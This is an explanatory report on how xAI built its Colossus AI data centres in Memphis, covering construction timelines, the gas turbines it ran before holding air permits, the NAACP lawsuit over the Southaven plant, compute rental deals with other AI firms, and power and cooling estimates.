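# xAI's Colossus in Memphis: how a frontier AI cluster was built faster than its air permits

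## The company, the two data centres and the power plant

Colossus is the name xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, gave to two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI built the first in 122 days in an empty appliance factory, opened it in mid-2024, and began work on a second, larger one in 2025. The public grid could not deliver enough electricity on that schedule, so xAI brought in gas turbines, first beside the factory and then at a plant just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. It ran turbines at both sites before it held the air permits that the federal Clean Air Act requires for large new sources of pollution.

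Mississippi's regulator and the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, disagree about whether it needed the permits. The regulator holds that portable turbines may run for up to a year without one. The NAACP sued in April 2026, arguing that the Southaven turbines amount to an unpermitted power station. This dispute over air pollution also bears on AI governance, because many proposals for overseeing advanced AI assume that governments can find the largest data centres and impose conditions before they start up. Memphis is a fairly direct test of that assumption, because a permit system had existed for decades and the turbines stood in the open.

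### xAI and its sites

Musk founded xAI in March 2023. Its main product is Grok, a family of AI models that answer questions, write code and make images. Many people use Grok through X, Musk's social network. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI. The business took the trade name SpaceXAI in July 2026 and SpaceXSI in October, so press reports use three names for the same company.

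xAI was in a hurry to build a training cluster, which is thousands of AI chips connected by a fast network so that they can train one model. The chips are mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs, from the American company Nvidia. Each chip works on a share of the calculation, then exchanges results with the others, repeatedly for weeks or months. Slow links leave expensive chips idle, so builders pack the chips close together, which concentrates the demand for electricity at one site.

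According to the prospectus for its June 2026 share sale, SpaceX spent $7.7 billion in capital on its AI business in the first three months of that year, more than three times what it spent on rockets and satellite internet combined. The company believes its Memphis clusters are the largest for AI training on Earth, and puts the computing power of the two sites at about 1.0 gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts.

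Colossus 1 occupies the former Electrolux factory in south-west Memphis, a 785,000-square-foot building that had been vacant since the appliance maker left in 2020. It holds more than 220,000 GPUs of several generations. Colossus 2 is several miles to the south-east, in the Whitehaven neighbourhood on the city's southern edge, where an xAI affiliate bought a property of about one million square feet in March 2025.

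The Southaven plant is a short way south of Colossus 2, across the state line in Mississippi. xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech runs it. The plant burns gas in Mississippi to supply electricity to Tennessee, as Gaffney wrote in September 2026 in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. The NAACP gives its address as 2875 Stanton Road South. The nearest homes are half a mile away and an elementary school is a mile away, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by Earthjustice, one of the two law organisations representing the NAACP.

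xAI started with 18 turbines at the plant in the summer of 2025 and had 57 by June 2026, according to court filings described in Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). Gaffney reports that state regulators counted 69 in July, with a combined capacity of about 1,775 megawatts. That is well above the 1,000 megawatts of computing power that SpaceX gave for both data centres a month earlier. Some of the extra capacity may be for cooling, breakdowns and maintenance, and some may be for growth, since xAI bought a third building in the area in December 2025, aiming to reach nearly two gigawatts.

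### Megawatts, turbines and exhaust

A watt measures the rate at which a machine makes or uses electricity, and a megawatt is a million watts. Gaffney equates the 1,775 megawatts at Southaven with the needs of more than 1.4 million homes, or nearly 800 homes per megawatt. At that ratio, Colossus 1, at a little over 300 megawatts, can draw about as much as 240,000 homes. The comparison uses average household demand but assumes that every turbine at the plant runs at full power, so it probably overstates what the plant supplies on an ordinary day.

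The turbines at issue work much like jet engines. A compressor forces air into a chamber, where burning natural gas heats it, and the hot gas then spins bladed wheels whose shaft turns a generator. In a simple-cycle turbine, the exhaust then leaves through a stack, still at several hundred degrees. A combined-cycle power station uses that exhaust to boil water and drive a second turbine with the steam. It generates roughly 50% more electricity from the same gas, but it needs boilers and condensers and usually takes years to build. Simple-cycle units waste more fuel, but they can be delivered on trailers.

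The turbines described as "mobile" are very large. In May 2026 the NAACP told the court that each Southaven turbine weighs 200,000 pounds (about 90 tonnes) and is more than 100 feet long, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down Gas* (2026).

Burning gas this way makes nitrogen oxides, or NOx. The nitrogen in air reacts with very little at ordinary temperatures, but in a hot flame it combines with oxygen to form nitric oxide (NO) and some nitrogen dioxide (NO2). Much of the NO then turns into NO2 in the open air. NO2 inflames the airways and can set off asthma attacks. In sunlight, NOx also reacts with vapours from fuels, solvents and trees to produce ozone, the main irritant in smog, and further reactions turn some of the NOx into particles fine enough to lodge deep in the lungs. These reactions take hours, so some of the harm falls on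 people far downwind. Earthjustice, which is counsel for one side, links turbine pollution to asthma, other respiratory disease, heart problems and certain cancers. The effects of ozone and fine particles on the lungs and heart are well established, but it is much harder to establish how much these turbines add to air pollution in Memphis and Southaven.

An operator can remove most of the NOx before it leaves the stack. The usual equipment is selective catalytic reduction, or SCR. The operator sprays ammonia into the exhaust and passes the mixture through a honeycomb coated with a catalyst, a material that speeds up a reaction without being used up in it. On that surface the ammonia and the nitric oxide become nitrogen and water:

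4 NO + 4 NH₃ + O₂ → 4 N₂ + 6 H₂O

The method is "selective" because the ammonia reacts with the NOx in preference to the far more plentiful oxygen around it. A well-run system commonly removes 80 to 90 per cent of the NOx, sometimes more. However, the catalyst housing is bulky and a little ammonia escapes. The exhaust of a simple-cycle turbine is also often too hot for ordinary catalysts, so the operator has to cool it with extra air or buy a catalyst that tolerates more heat. Because a turbine can generate electricity without SCR, an operator in a hurry has little commercial reason to wait for it, and a permit is the main thing that can require it to.

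### Regulators, utilities and plaintiffs

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) writes the national rules under the Clean Air Act and leaves most permitting to state and local bodies. The Shelby County Health Department handles permits in Memphis, and the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality handles them in Southaven, across the state line. xAI put the generators for Colossus 2 in Southaven, which placed them under the Mississippi agency, while the data centre itself stayed in Shelby County. Gizmodo reported that the agency eventually issued xAI a permit for a 41-turbine plant in March 2026.

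Grid electricity in Memphis comes through two public bodies. The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) generates power and sells it in bulk across the region. Memphis Light, Gas and Water, the city's utility, delivers it to customers. A cluster of this size needs the TVA to supply the power and the utility to connect the site.

The NAACP and its Mississippi State Conference brought the lawsuit. They are represented by two non-profit legal organisations, Earthjustice, which works nationally, and the Southern Environmental Law Center, which works in the South. The plaintiffs date the first Southaven turbines to 1 August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*. The federal Department of Justice sided with xAI in June 2026. The court has so far let the suit proceed, affirming that the NAACP has standing to bring it,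 according to Ireland (2026) in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*.

### Who uses the clusters now

xAI built Colossus for Grok, and it now rents much of it to competitors. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced that it would use all of the computing capacity at Colossus 1. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* puts that at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, available within the month. xAI published its own notice the same day, SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026), with the same number of GPUs and the chip types: H100, H200 and the newer GB200.

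Both companies said the capacity would go to Claude's paying subscribers. Serving them mostly means inference, or running finished models, whereas xAI had built the site to train new ones. xAI would continue its own work at another site, Colossus 2, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), and SpaceX stated in its prospectus that the next model, Grok-5, was in training there.

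The rental was soon larger than the May announcements suggested. In its prospectus, SpaceX described agreements with Anthropic covering about 325,000 GPUs across both sites, for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. If Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, roughly 100,000 of those GPUs must be in Colossus 2, which depends on the Southaven turbines. After the first three months, either company could end the arrangement with 90 days' notice.

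By autumn the two companies had enlarged the deal again. Anthropic disclosed in a filing with the American securities regulator that its spending under the agreements could reach $120.5 billion by 2029, as the Chinese outlet TMTPost reported in *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026). The monthly bill would be about $3.1 billion once xAI had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Anthropic could end up spending less, because the agreements can still be ended on 90 days' notice. Under the new terms, however, neither side can give notice before January 2027, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX*, a newsletter comparison of the two companies' filings by Cape Fear Advisors (2026).

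Other tenants followed. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 GPUs, and called the deal bridge capacity while demand for its Gemini Enterprise service surged, The Next Web reported. Fortune (2026) calculated that this contract and the original Anthropic one could bring in about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's total 2025 revenue. Reflection, a start-up that develops open-source models, took space in Colossus 2 at $150 million a month from July 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). The Pentagon buys the use of Grok rather than data centre capacity, under a contract worth up to $200 million.

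Because of these rentals, a court order to stop the turbines at Southaven would now interrupt work at Anthropic and Reflection, and SpaceX would lose rent as well as research time. In the summer of 2025, such an order would have delayed only one company's models.

### Main events, 2024 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | xAI chooses the former Electrolux factory in Memphis |
| June 2024 | The Greater Memphis Chamber announces the project |
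| July 2024 | Colossus 1 begins operating |
| November 2024 | The TVA approves more than 100 megawatts of grid power for Colossus 1 |
| March 2025 | An xAI affiliate buys the Whitehaven property for Colossus 2 |
| July 2025 | The Shelby County Health Department grants an air permit for turbines at Colossus 1 |
| August 2025 | xAI begins installing and running turbines at Southaven |
| January 2026 | The EPA issues revised standards for gas turbines |
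| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX acquires xAI |
| March 2026 | Mississippi grants a permit for 41 turbines at Southaven |
| April 2026 | The NAACP sues xAI and MZX Tech |
| 6 May 2026 | Anthropic and xAI announce the rental of Colossus 1; the NAACP asks the court to halt the Southaven turbines |
| June 2026 | The Department of Justice moves to intervene on xAI's side |
| October 2026 | The court rejects the Justice Department's attempt to end the suit, then denies xAI's motion to dismiss it |

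## How the first cluster was assembled in 122 days

On 2 September 2024 Musk announced that xAI had brought 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs online in Memphis over the Labor Day weekend. "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days," he wrote, as Hetzner reported in *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus* (2024). The weekend ran from 31 August to 2 September, so the 122 days began between 1 and 3 May.

Satellite images show work starting slightly earlier. *Colossus 1*, an entry in the research organisation Epoch AI's database of large data centres, lists the first visible work, a new road, under 24 April. Measured from then, the build took about 131 days, still far less than the 18 to 24 months Musk says he was first quoted.

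### Four figures that reports mix up

| Figure | What it measures | Approximate dates |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 24 months | The quote for a new data centre | None, because xAI turned it down |
| 122 days | Start of site work to 100,000 GPUs online | 1–3 May to 31 August–2 September 2024 |
| 19 days | First rack on the floor to first training | 3 July to 22 July 2024 |
| 92 days | Growth from 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs | Early November 2024 to early February 2025 |

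Nvidia, which supplied the chips and the network, said in a press release of 28 October 2024 that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived on the floor (NVIDIA, 2024). According to Converge Digest, Musk posted on 22 July that training had begun at about 4:20 that morning, so the first rack probably arrived around 3 July. The 122 days therefore consisted of about two months of work on the building, 19 days to start the first training run, and six weeks to bring the remaining chips into service.

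The July run must have used only part of the cluster. Epoch AI estimates that only 25,000 GPUs were running on 11 August, nearly three weeks after Musk's post described a cluster of 100,000. The building has four halls of about 25,000 GPUs each, so xAI could train in one hall while crews filled the others.

The 19 days came after two months of building work, but many reports gave them as the time for the entire project. The confusion seems to go back to a podcast interview in October 2024, in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the achievement "superhuman". TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang talks about Elon Musk building world's largest supercomputer* describes the 19 days as covering everything from approval of the concept, through construction of the "factory", to the first training. HotHardware's *Configuring 100K NVIDIA H200 GPUs Usually Takes Years But Musk Did It*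 also gives 19 days for setting up the whole cluster, and its headline names the wrong chip.

xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* lists 122 days for the first phase and 92 for the doubling, a total of 214. The same page gives a timeline of 276 days from ground-breaking to 200,000 GPUs, which leaves 62 days in neither phase. If the count started at the beginning of May 2024, day 276 fell in the first days of February 2025, and the 92 days began around the start of November 2024.

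Other evidence fits such a pause. The cluster still had 100,000 GPUs in early December, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Elon Musk's xAI Plans Massive Expansion of AI Supercomputer in Memphis*, and 200,000 were online by 17 February 2025, according to Epoch AI. The doubling therefore took about five months from the completion of the first phase, which is still fast, but xAI's figure leaves out a two-month gap.

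### The site and the building

When xAI launched its Grok 3 model in February 2025, Musk said that waiting 18 to 24 months meant "losing is a certainty", and that xAI had to find an existing building because it could not put one up in time. The team looked for a vacant factory in good condition, according to NewsNation's *Elon Musk finally reveals 'why Memphis' for xAI supercomputer*, and the Electrolux plant fit that description.

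Phoenix Investors, the factory's previous buyer, had paid $35 million for the building, which sits on 216 acres, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk's xAI to build US' most advanced supercomputer in Memphis, TN*. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the first 100,000-GPU cluster at $5.3 billion, about 150 times as much.

xAI used an existing building, so it did not have to build foundations, walls or a roof. In its prospectus, SpaceX compares the 122 days with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre on undeveloped land. This overstates xAI's speed advantage, because the benchmark includes putting up a building. Epoch AI's method for estimating opening dates from satellite images provides a better comparison. It allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, the typical time for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network.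 xAI had a roof on the first day and began training about 80 days later, roughly half the usual time for the same work. Even this comparison slightly understates xAI's speed, since a purpose-built shell, unlike an appliance factory, normally comes with plans for heavy power and cooling.

The 122 days do not include the site search. Musk and xAI had reportedly been in talks with Memphis officials since March 2024, according to Government Technology's *What city will be home to the supercomputer behind Elon Musk's xAI*. The public learned of the project on 5 June, the date of Hardiman's report, *Elon Musk-founded xAI to build 'gigafactory of compute' in Memphis* (2024), about five weeks into the 122 days. Hetzner writes that xAI selected the site only in June, probably confusing the announcement with the decision. A spokeswoman for the city's utility confirmed to NPR that utility officials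 had signed nondisclosure agreements (Michigan Public, 2024).

Even investors may not have expected this schedule. Musk told them in a May 2024 presentation that he wanted the supercomputer running by "next fall", probably meaning autumn 2025, Quartz reported, citing The Information. He was also considering a partnership with Oracle, the software and cloud company, when work in Memphis had either started or was about to start.

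### Chips, racks and network

xAI could not have ordered 100,000 H100s in May and had them on the floor in July. Microsoft, Google and Amazon were competing for the same chips, so most of the orders almost certainly came before the site work, and the 122 days leave that wait out too.

Tesla, Musk's electric-car company, planned to spend $3 billion to $4 billion on Nvidia hardware in 2024, which made Musk a valued customer. Hetzner writes that xAI got a head start by taking chips that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, but gives no number, so it's uncertain how many of the first cluster's chips came from Tesla.

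The chips arrived in finished racks, which the server manufacturers Dell and Supermicro assembled elsewhere while crews were still preparing the Memphis factory. Much of the plumbing and wiring was therefore done before the racks reached the site. In Supermicro's version, each server holds eight GPUs and each rack holds eight servers, so 100,000 GPUs need nearly 1,600 racks. A manifold in each rack carries cool liquid to the servers and warm liquid away. Supermicro's *Success Story xAI Colossus Cluster* describes hoses with quick disconnects that a technician can work with one hand, and servers on trays that slide out for repair while the rack stays in place.

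If Epoch AI's estimates are right, the pace rose sharply towards the end. xAI brought about 10 racks a day into service from 3 July to 11 August, and more than 50 a day from then until 2 September. Some of the later racks may already have been on the floor, waiting for power or cooling.

Next came the network, for which xAI chose Nvidia's Spectrum-X, a version of Ethernet, the standard technology for connecting computers. Most large training clusters had used InfiniBand, which is more specialised. The Colossus network lets one server read another's memory without involving the processors at either end. In ordinary Ethernet, many large streams of data can land on the same link at once and slow each other down, which leaves chips idle. Spectrum-X steers traffic around congestion, and Nvidia reports that it sustained 95% of the network's theoretical throughput at Colossus, against 60% for standard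 Ethernet at that scale. These are Nvidia's figures for its own product, and they measure how well the cluster runs. It's hard to tell whether choosing Ethernet saved any construction time.

### Cooling, and work at four in the morning

Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so 130 megawatts of computing needs roughly 130 megawatts of cooling. A permanent plant for that load takes time to design and build, so xAI rented cooling equipment instead. According to *How xAI turned a factory shell into an AI 'Colossus'* (Buntz, 2025), the company leased a quarter of all the mobile cooling capacity in the United States, along with generators.

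The permanent equipment came much later. Epoch AI's images show large cooling towers going up in September 2025, a year after the cluster opened, and the last of the air-cooled chillers out of use by February 2026. xAI started with whatever equipment it could rent and replaced it while the chips were already in use. But if one cluster uses a quarter of a country's rental cooling, only a few companies can build this way at the same time.

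With racks, network and cooling in place, the team still had to make the machines work together. Buntz relays some of the problems that xAI's staff described at the Grok 3 launch. Servers had mismatched versions of the BIOS, the basic software that starts a computer, and engineers unplugged network cables one by one to find unstable connections. Cosmic rays occasionally flipped a bit in memory. Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, warned that one such error could disrupt a training run across 100,000 GPUs.

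Musk recalled fixing a BIOS mismatch at 4:20 a.m., and he said training also began at 4:20 a.m. He is fond of the number 420, so the exact time may not be accurate, but both stories suggest that people were working through the night. That matches the management method he promotes, which SpaceX calls "The Algorithm." Its steps, in order, are to question each requirement, delete what is unnecessary, simplify what remains, speed it up, and automate it.

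xAI probably saved more time by overlapping tasks than by working long shifts. In a conventional project, a developer secures land and a grid connection, puts up the building, installs cooling and electrical gear, and only then brings in computers. At Colossus 1, Nvidia was making chips before xAI had a site, and the server makers were filling racks while crews worked on the factory. Rented generators and chillers substituted for a grid connection and a cooling plant that had not yet been built, and training started before most of the GPUs had arrived. The 122 days were the time xAI took to get this particular building ready to run the racks, the one stage it could not overlap with another.

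The largest item the 122-day count leaves out is the grid connection. *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk's lofty* (Mathews, 2025) reports that in January 2025, four months after the count ended, Memphis's utility was still working to meet xAI's first requests for power when the company announced plans for a rapid expansion. Epoch AI's images show the site's second substation almost connected in March 2025 and its third connected by February 2026. If the count had run until the site had permanent power and cooling, Colossus 1 would have taken closer to two years than four months, although it more than doubled in size in that time.

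### Colossus 2

xAI bought the Whitehaven warehouse, and two adjoining plots totalling 100 acres, on 7 March 2025. The date comes from Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Crews had started clearing land a week earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. The recipe was the same as before: an existing shell, standard liquid-cooled racks, and power from gas turbines. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* describes the rack, and not the room, as the unit of design, which is what made the first project easy to repeat.

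By 22 August, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues had counted 119 air-cooled chillers outside, which provide about 200 megawatts of cooling. They concluded that xAI had done in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months. But the chillers alone did not show that the data centre was working. The turbines in Southaven were in place but not fully connected on 8 September and looked ready on 19 October, so Epoch AI dates the first cluster to October. It held about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and drew 210 megawatts. xAI took between six and seven and a half months from the purchase, still about half the 15 months at the rival site.

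In its prospectus, SpaceX gives a much shorter time for Colossus 2, 91 days, and calls it even faster than the 122 days at Colossus 1. It does not say when the 91 days began. Counting back from the period when the cluster must have started running, they began between early June and 20 July 2025, at least three months after the purchase. Musk posted about racks already in place in July, so the count may have started at about the time the first racks arrived. The 122 days at Colossus 1 started with building work. Counted the same way, Colossus 2 took longer, though it was also larger and needed a power plant in another state.

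SpaceX says it built the second cluster, 110,000 GB300 chips drawing 220 megawatts, in 64 days. If that work had started as soon as the first cluster was finished, it would have ended by late December. Epoch AI saw no sign of the extra capacity in a January image and counts it only from April 2026. Either Epoch AI missed a cluster that was already running, or there was a gap between phases, as there had been at Colossus 1.

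Early in 2026, Musk said that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, but Epoch AI's researchers found cooling for only about 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 490 megawatts of computing equipment in April and 946 in mid-June, after a third expansion of at least 220,000 chips. It expects about 1,530 megawatts in early 2027, when a third building should be complete.

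Epoch AI estimates power from the size and number of cooling fans, and warns that actual cooling capacity could be twice or half what its model gives. Where it could check its results against another estimate, they were off by a factor of 1.5 or less. For Colossus 2, the cooling, the turbines and SpaceX's own figures point to roughly the same total in June, so the estimate of nearly a gigawatt is probably sound.

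The number of chips at Colossus 2 is less certain. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* gives 770,000, including those at Colossus 1. Subtracting Colossus 1's roughly 220,000 GPUs leaves 550,000, which matches the estimate for Colossus 2 by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. The three clusters in SpaceX's prospectus add up to at least 440,000. Part of the difference may come from which sites the name covers, since "COLOSSUS II" in SpaceX's *S-1/A#1*, an earlier version of the prospectus, includes data centres in Southaven as well as Memphis.

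### Other large sites

Epoch AI also publishes estimates for rival data centres. It converts different chips into the number of H100s that would give the same computing power. The table shows its latest estimate for each site at three dates, in thousands of H100 equivalents. Some of the June figures for the rival sites were projections.

| Site | End of October 2025 | Early April 2026 | End of June 2026 |
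|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | 280 | 560 | 1,110 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300 | 690 | 820 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 90 | 490 | 760 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370 | 370 | 740 |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 130 | 250 | 510 |

Colossus 2 went from third place to first in eight months by adding about 830,000 H100 equivalents. Meta added about 670,000 at Prometheus in the same period, so xAI's lead in pace is smaller than its reputation suggests. Colossus 1 took the record from a Google site in September 2024 by about 25%, and lost it to New Carlisle in June 2025. Since then the record has roughly doubled every seven months.

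xAI's advantage is clearest in the time from first work on the land to large scale. In late 2025 Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power, including cooling. xAI was at the bottom of that range with a projected 12 months. Going by Epoch AI's later images, Colossus 2 passed the mark some time between April and mid-June 2026, after 13 to 15 and a half months. That was slower than planned, and a good deal slower than the forecast in Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, which had a gigawatt as possible three months after the first 200 megawatts. It was still quick for a site of this size.

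### What money could speed up

Most of the money was spent on chips. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of Colossus 1 at $12.9 billion, and that of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion by June 2026. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that an early draft of the filing gave a construction cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters at Colossus 2, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. For 430 megawatts, that is about $1.2 billion, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of $18.6 billion for the site at that stage, including chips. SpaceX removed the figure from the published version, and it's unclear whether the figure included the power plant.

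This ratio explains why xAI would pay heavily for speed in the cheaper parts of the project. If the $5.3 billion first cluster has a useful life of five years, each idle day wastes about $3 million. Renting chillers at a premium or paying crews to work nights is cheap by comparison.

For a while, money was the constraint. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that Nvidia had allocated xAI the chips for Colossus 2, but that xAI still had to raise the capital to buy them. They put the total cost in the tens of billions of dollars, for a company with little revenue from outside Musk's own businesses. xAI evidently found the funds, since the chips were running by the following summer.

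Money did much less to speed up the grid connection. A utility has to study the load, order transformers and build substations, and paying more doesn't shorten that work by much. xAI spent money on gas turbines at both sites to avoid the wait. In 2026 Colossus 1 had 300 megawatts of grid power, according to Cleanview, while Colossus 2, with several times as much computing power, had no utility supply.

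## Power from leased gas turbines before the grid arrived

When xAI started training in Memphis in July 2024, the old Electrolux factory could draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, Data Center Dynamics reported. Running all 100,000 GPUs would take about 155 megawatts, according to estimates cited by Tom's Hardware. At that rate of 1.55 kilowatts per GPU, which includes a share of the building's other power use, the grid connection could have run about 5,000 GPUs.

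The chips use less than half of this power. Each H100 draws at least 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw at least 70 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk powers new 'World's Fastest AI Data Center*. The rest goes to the servers' other components, the network and the cooling.

Memphis had enough electricity overall. Demand on the city's utility normally peaks at about 3,000 megawatts in summer, so xAI's request for 150 megawatts would add only 5%. But delivering that power to the factory required a bigger substation (the equipment that lowers the voltage of incoming power) and a new transmission line. WREG, a Memphis television station, reported that the utility would first raise a nearby substation to 50 megawatts by 1 August 2024, for $760,000, and that xAI would then build a new 150-megawatt substation by 2025, if the TVA's board agreed.

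The board agreed in November 2024, removing the last major regulatory hurdle, according to E&E News' *TVA backs Elon Musk plan to power 'world's largest supercomputer'*. But the substation still had to be built, and in January 2025 the utility could not say when or if it would supply a further 150 megawatts xAI had requested, according to *xAI could have power problems in Memphis* (Mathews, 2025). "It is a physics problem, not a political problem," the utility's chief executive, Doug McGowen, told the city council.

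xAI was connected to the new substation by 1 May 2025, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). The utility bills described in The Daily Memphian's *From partial records to massive bills* (2026) show xAI's use of grid power climbing in April. The full 150 megawatts therefore arrived about six months after the approval, and eight months after Musk announced that all 100,000 GPUs were online.

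### From the gas main to the chips

xAI filled the gap with generators that burn natural gas. It built a gas main to the site early in the project, as Hardiman (2024), in *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines*, reported. Glenn K. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on large computing systems, gives its diameter as 16 inches.

The generators came on trailers. A crew can park such a unit on a prepared pad, connect the gas, the power cables and the controls, test it and start it, usually within weeks. A conventional power station needs foundations and buildings first. xAI used at least three sizes of machine:

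| Machine | Approximate output | Where xAI used it |
|---|---|---|
| Small generators, reportedly from VoltaGrid | 2.5 MW | Colossus 1, 2024 |
| SMT-130, from Solar Turbines | 16 MW | Colossus 1 and Southaven |
| TM2500, from GE Vernova | About 30 MW | Southaven |

The make of the small generators is uncertain. The VoltaGrid name apparently came from an X user who had studied satellite images, while Data Center Dynamics believed the generators came from Quantum Fuel Systems. VoltaGrid is better known for piston engines than for turbines, so some of these machines may not have been turbines. The SMT-130 is the portable version of a standard industrial turbine, and the TM2500 is a jet engine adapted to drive a generator.

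xAI moved to much larger machines as it grew. The 18 generators known to be at Colossus 1 in August 2024 averaged 5.5 megawatts each, and the Southaven fleet averaged about 26 megawatts in July 2026, going by the state's count. Larger units need fewer connections for the same output, but losing one leaves a bigger hole in the supply.

Solaris Energy Infrastructure rents turbines to xAI, and its *SEI Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) lists transformers, switchgear, breakers and wiring among the equipment between the generators and the chips. The switchgear joins many generators into one supply, which works only if they are synchronised, and the breakers disconnect a faulty unit before it can damage the others. Transformers raise the voltage for transmission and lower it again at the data centre. For a given amount of power, doubling the voltage halves the current and cuts the heat lost in the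 cables to a quarter. Reducing that loss matters more at Southaven, where the power has to cross the state line, than at Colossus 1, where the generators stood beside the factory.

### Batteries for the swings of training

A training cluster is hard for a small power plant to supply. Its chips all calculate at once, then all wait while they exchange results, so the load can fall and rise by tens of megawatts within milliseconds. A 30-megawatt swing is about 1% of Memphis's summer demand, and thousands of machines on the wider grid help absorb it, but it is nearly a third of the output of the 18 generators at Colossus 1.

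A turbine cannot change its fuel supply that quickly, so its shaft speeds up when the load drops and slows down when the load returns. This changes the frequency of the current, and if the change is large enough, protective equipment disconnects the generator.

xAI's solution was to put Megapacks, Tesla's container-sized batteries, between the generators and the chips. The generators charge the batteries, and the batteries power the training jobs, according to the newsletter next BIG future. Battery electronics respond within milliseconds, so the generators can run at a nearly constant rate while the batteries take the swings. Other developers face the same problem. Analysts quoted by S&P Global (2026) describe the load of AI training as "volatile, spiky", and list smoothing it among the main uses of batteries at data centres.

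By May 2025, xAI had 150 megawatts of Megapack batteries at Colossus 1. The Greater Memphis Chamber described them as backup for outages and for times when the grid is short of power. They can power the site for a while but have to be recharged, so they could not have replaced the turbines during the months without a full grid connection.

### How much of the cluster could run in August 2024

The best evidence for the early power supply is a letter to the county health department dated 26 August 2024, Memphis Community Against Pollution's *xAI’s Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (2024), which three other groups also signed. It lists at least fourteen generators of 2.5 megawatts and four SMT-130s of 16 megawatts:

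14 × 2.5 MW + 4 × 16 MW = 35 MW + 64 MW = 99 MW

The grid supplied some power as well. Tom's Hardware reports that the utility did upgrade the existing substation to 50 megawatts over the summer. Assuming 1.55 kilowatts per GPU, the cluster could have run as follows:

| Power available | Total | GPUs running at once |
|---|---|---|
| Grid before the upgrade | 8 MW | 5,000 |
| Grid after the upgrade | 50 MW | 32,000 |
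| 18 generators alone | 99 MW | 64,000 |
| Generators and grid before the upgrade | 107 MW | 69,000 |
| Generators and grid after the upgrade | 149 MW | 96,000 |

With the upgrade, xAI had almost exactly enough power for the whole cluster when Musk announced it a week later, if every generator ran at its full rating. That is optimistic for Memphis in August, because turbines produce less power when the air is hot and therefore thinner. If the generators lost 10% of their output, the total would fall to about 139 megawatts, enough for 90,000 GPUs. If one SMT-130 failed at full output, xAI would lose power for another 10,000.

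The letter also mentions three more turbines on site that did not appear to be running yet. If they were of the smaller type, they would have added 7.5 megawatts, enough for all the turbines together to power 100,000 GPUs at full rating. Musk's announcement is therefore plausible as far as power goes, but xAI would have had little or no spare capacity.

xAI needed the generators for its first training run. In July, SemiAnalysis estimated that about 32,000 GPUs were online, according to Data Center Dynamics. Those GPUs would have needed about 50 megawatts, but the grid could supply only 8. Without generators, xAI could have run about a third of the cluster from August and would have had to wait until the following spring to run the rest.

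### The company that rents out the turbines

Much of this equipment was rented. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a Houston company, started out supplying equipment that handles sand and fluids for oil and gas wells, and entered the power business by buying Mobile Energy Rentals. According to its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), a single data centre customer provided 96% of its power revenue in 2024 and 88% in 2025.

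The annual report does not name this customer but states that it owns 49.9% of a joint venture called Stateline Power. Solaris Energy Infrastructure's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report, identifies the owner as MZX Tech, xAI's subsidiary. Solaris's revenue from the customer rose from $37.0 million in 2024 to $294.4 million in 2025, according to edgar.tools' *Business Segments* (2026). xAI's grid electricity in Memphis cost just over $50 million in 2025, The Daily Memphian found. The two sums show how much of xAI's spending on power went to rented machines, but they can't be used to compare prices because they cover different amounts of power.

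Solaris sublets some equipment that it rents from others. This earned it $44.6 million in the first three months of 2026, about 42% of its leasing revenue. The practice probably helps Solaris supply customers before manufacturers deliver its own orders.

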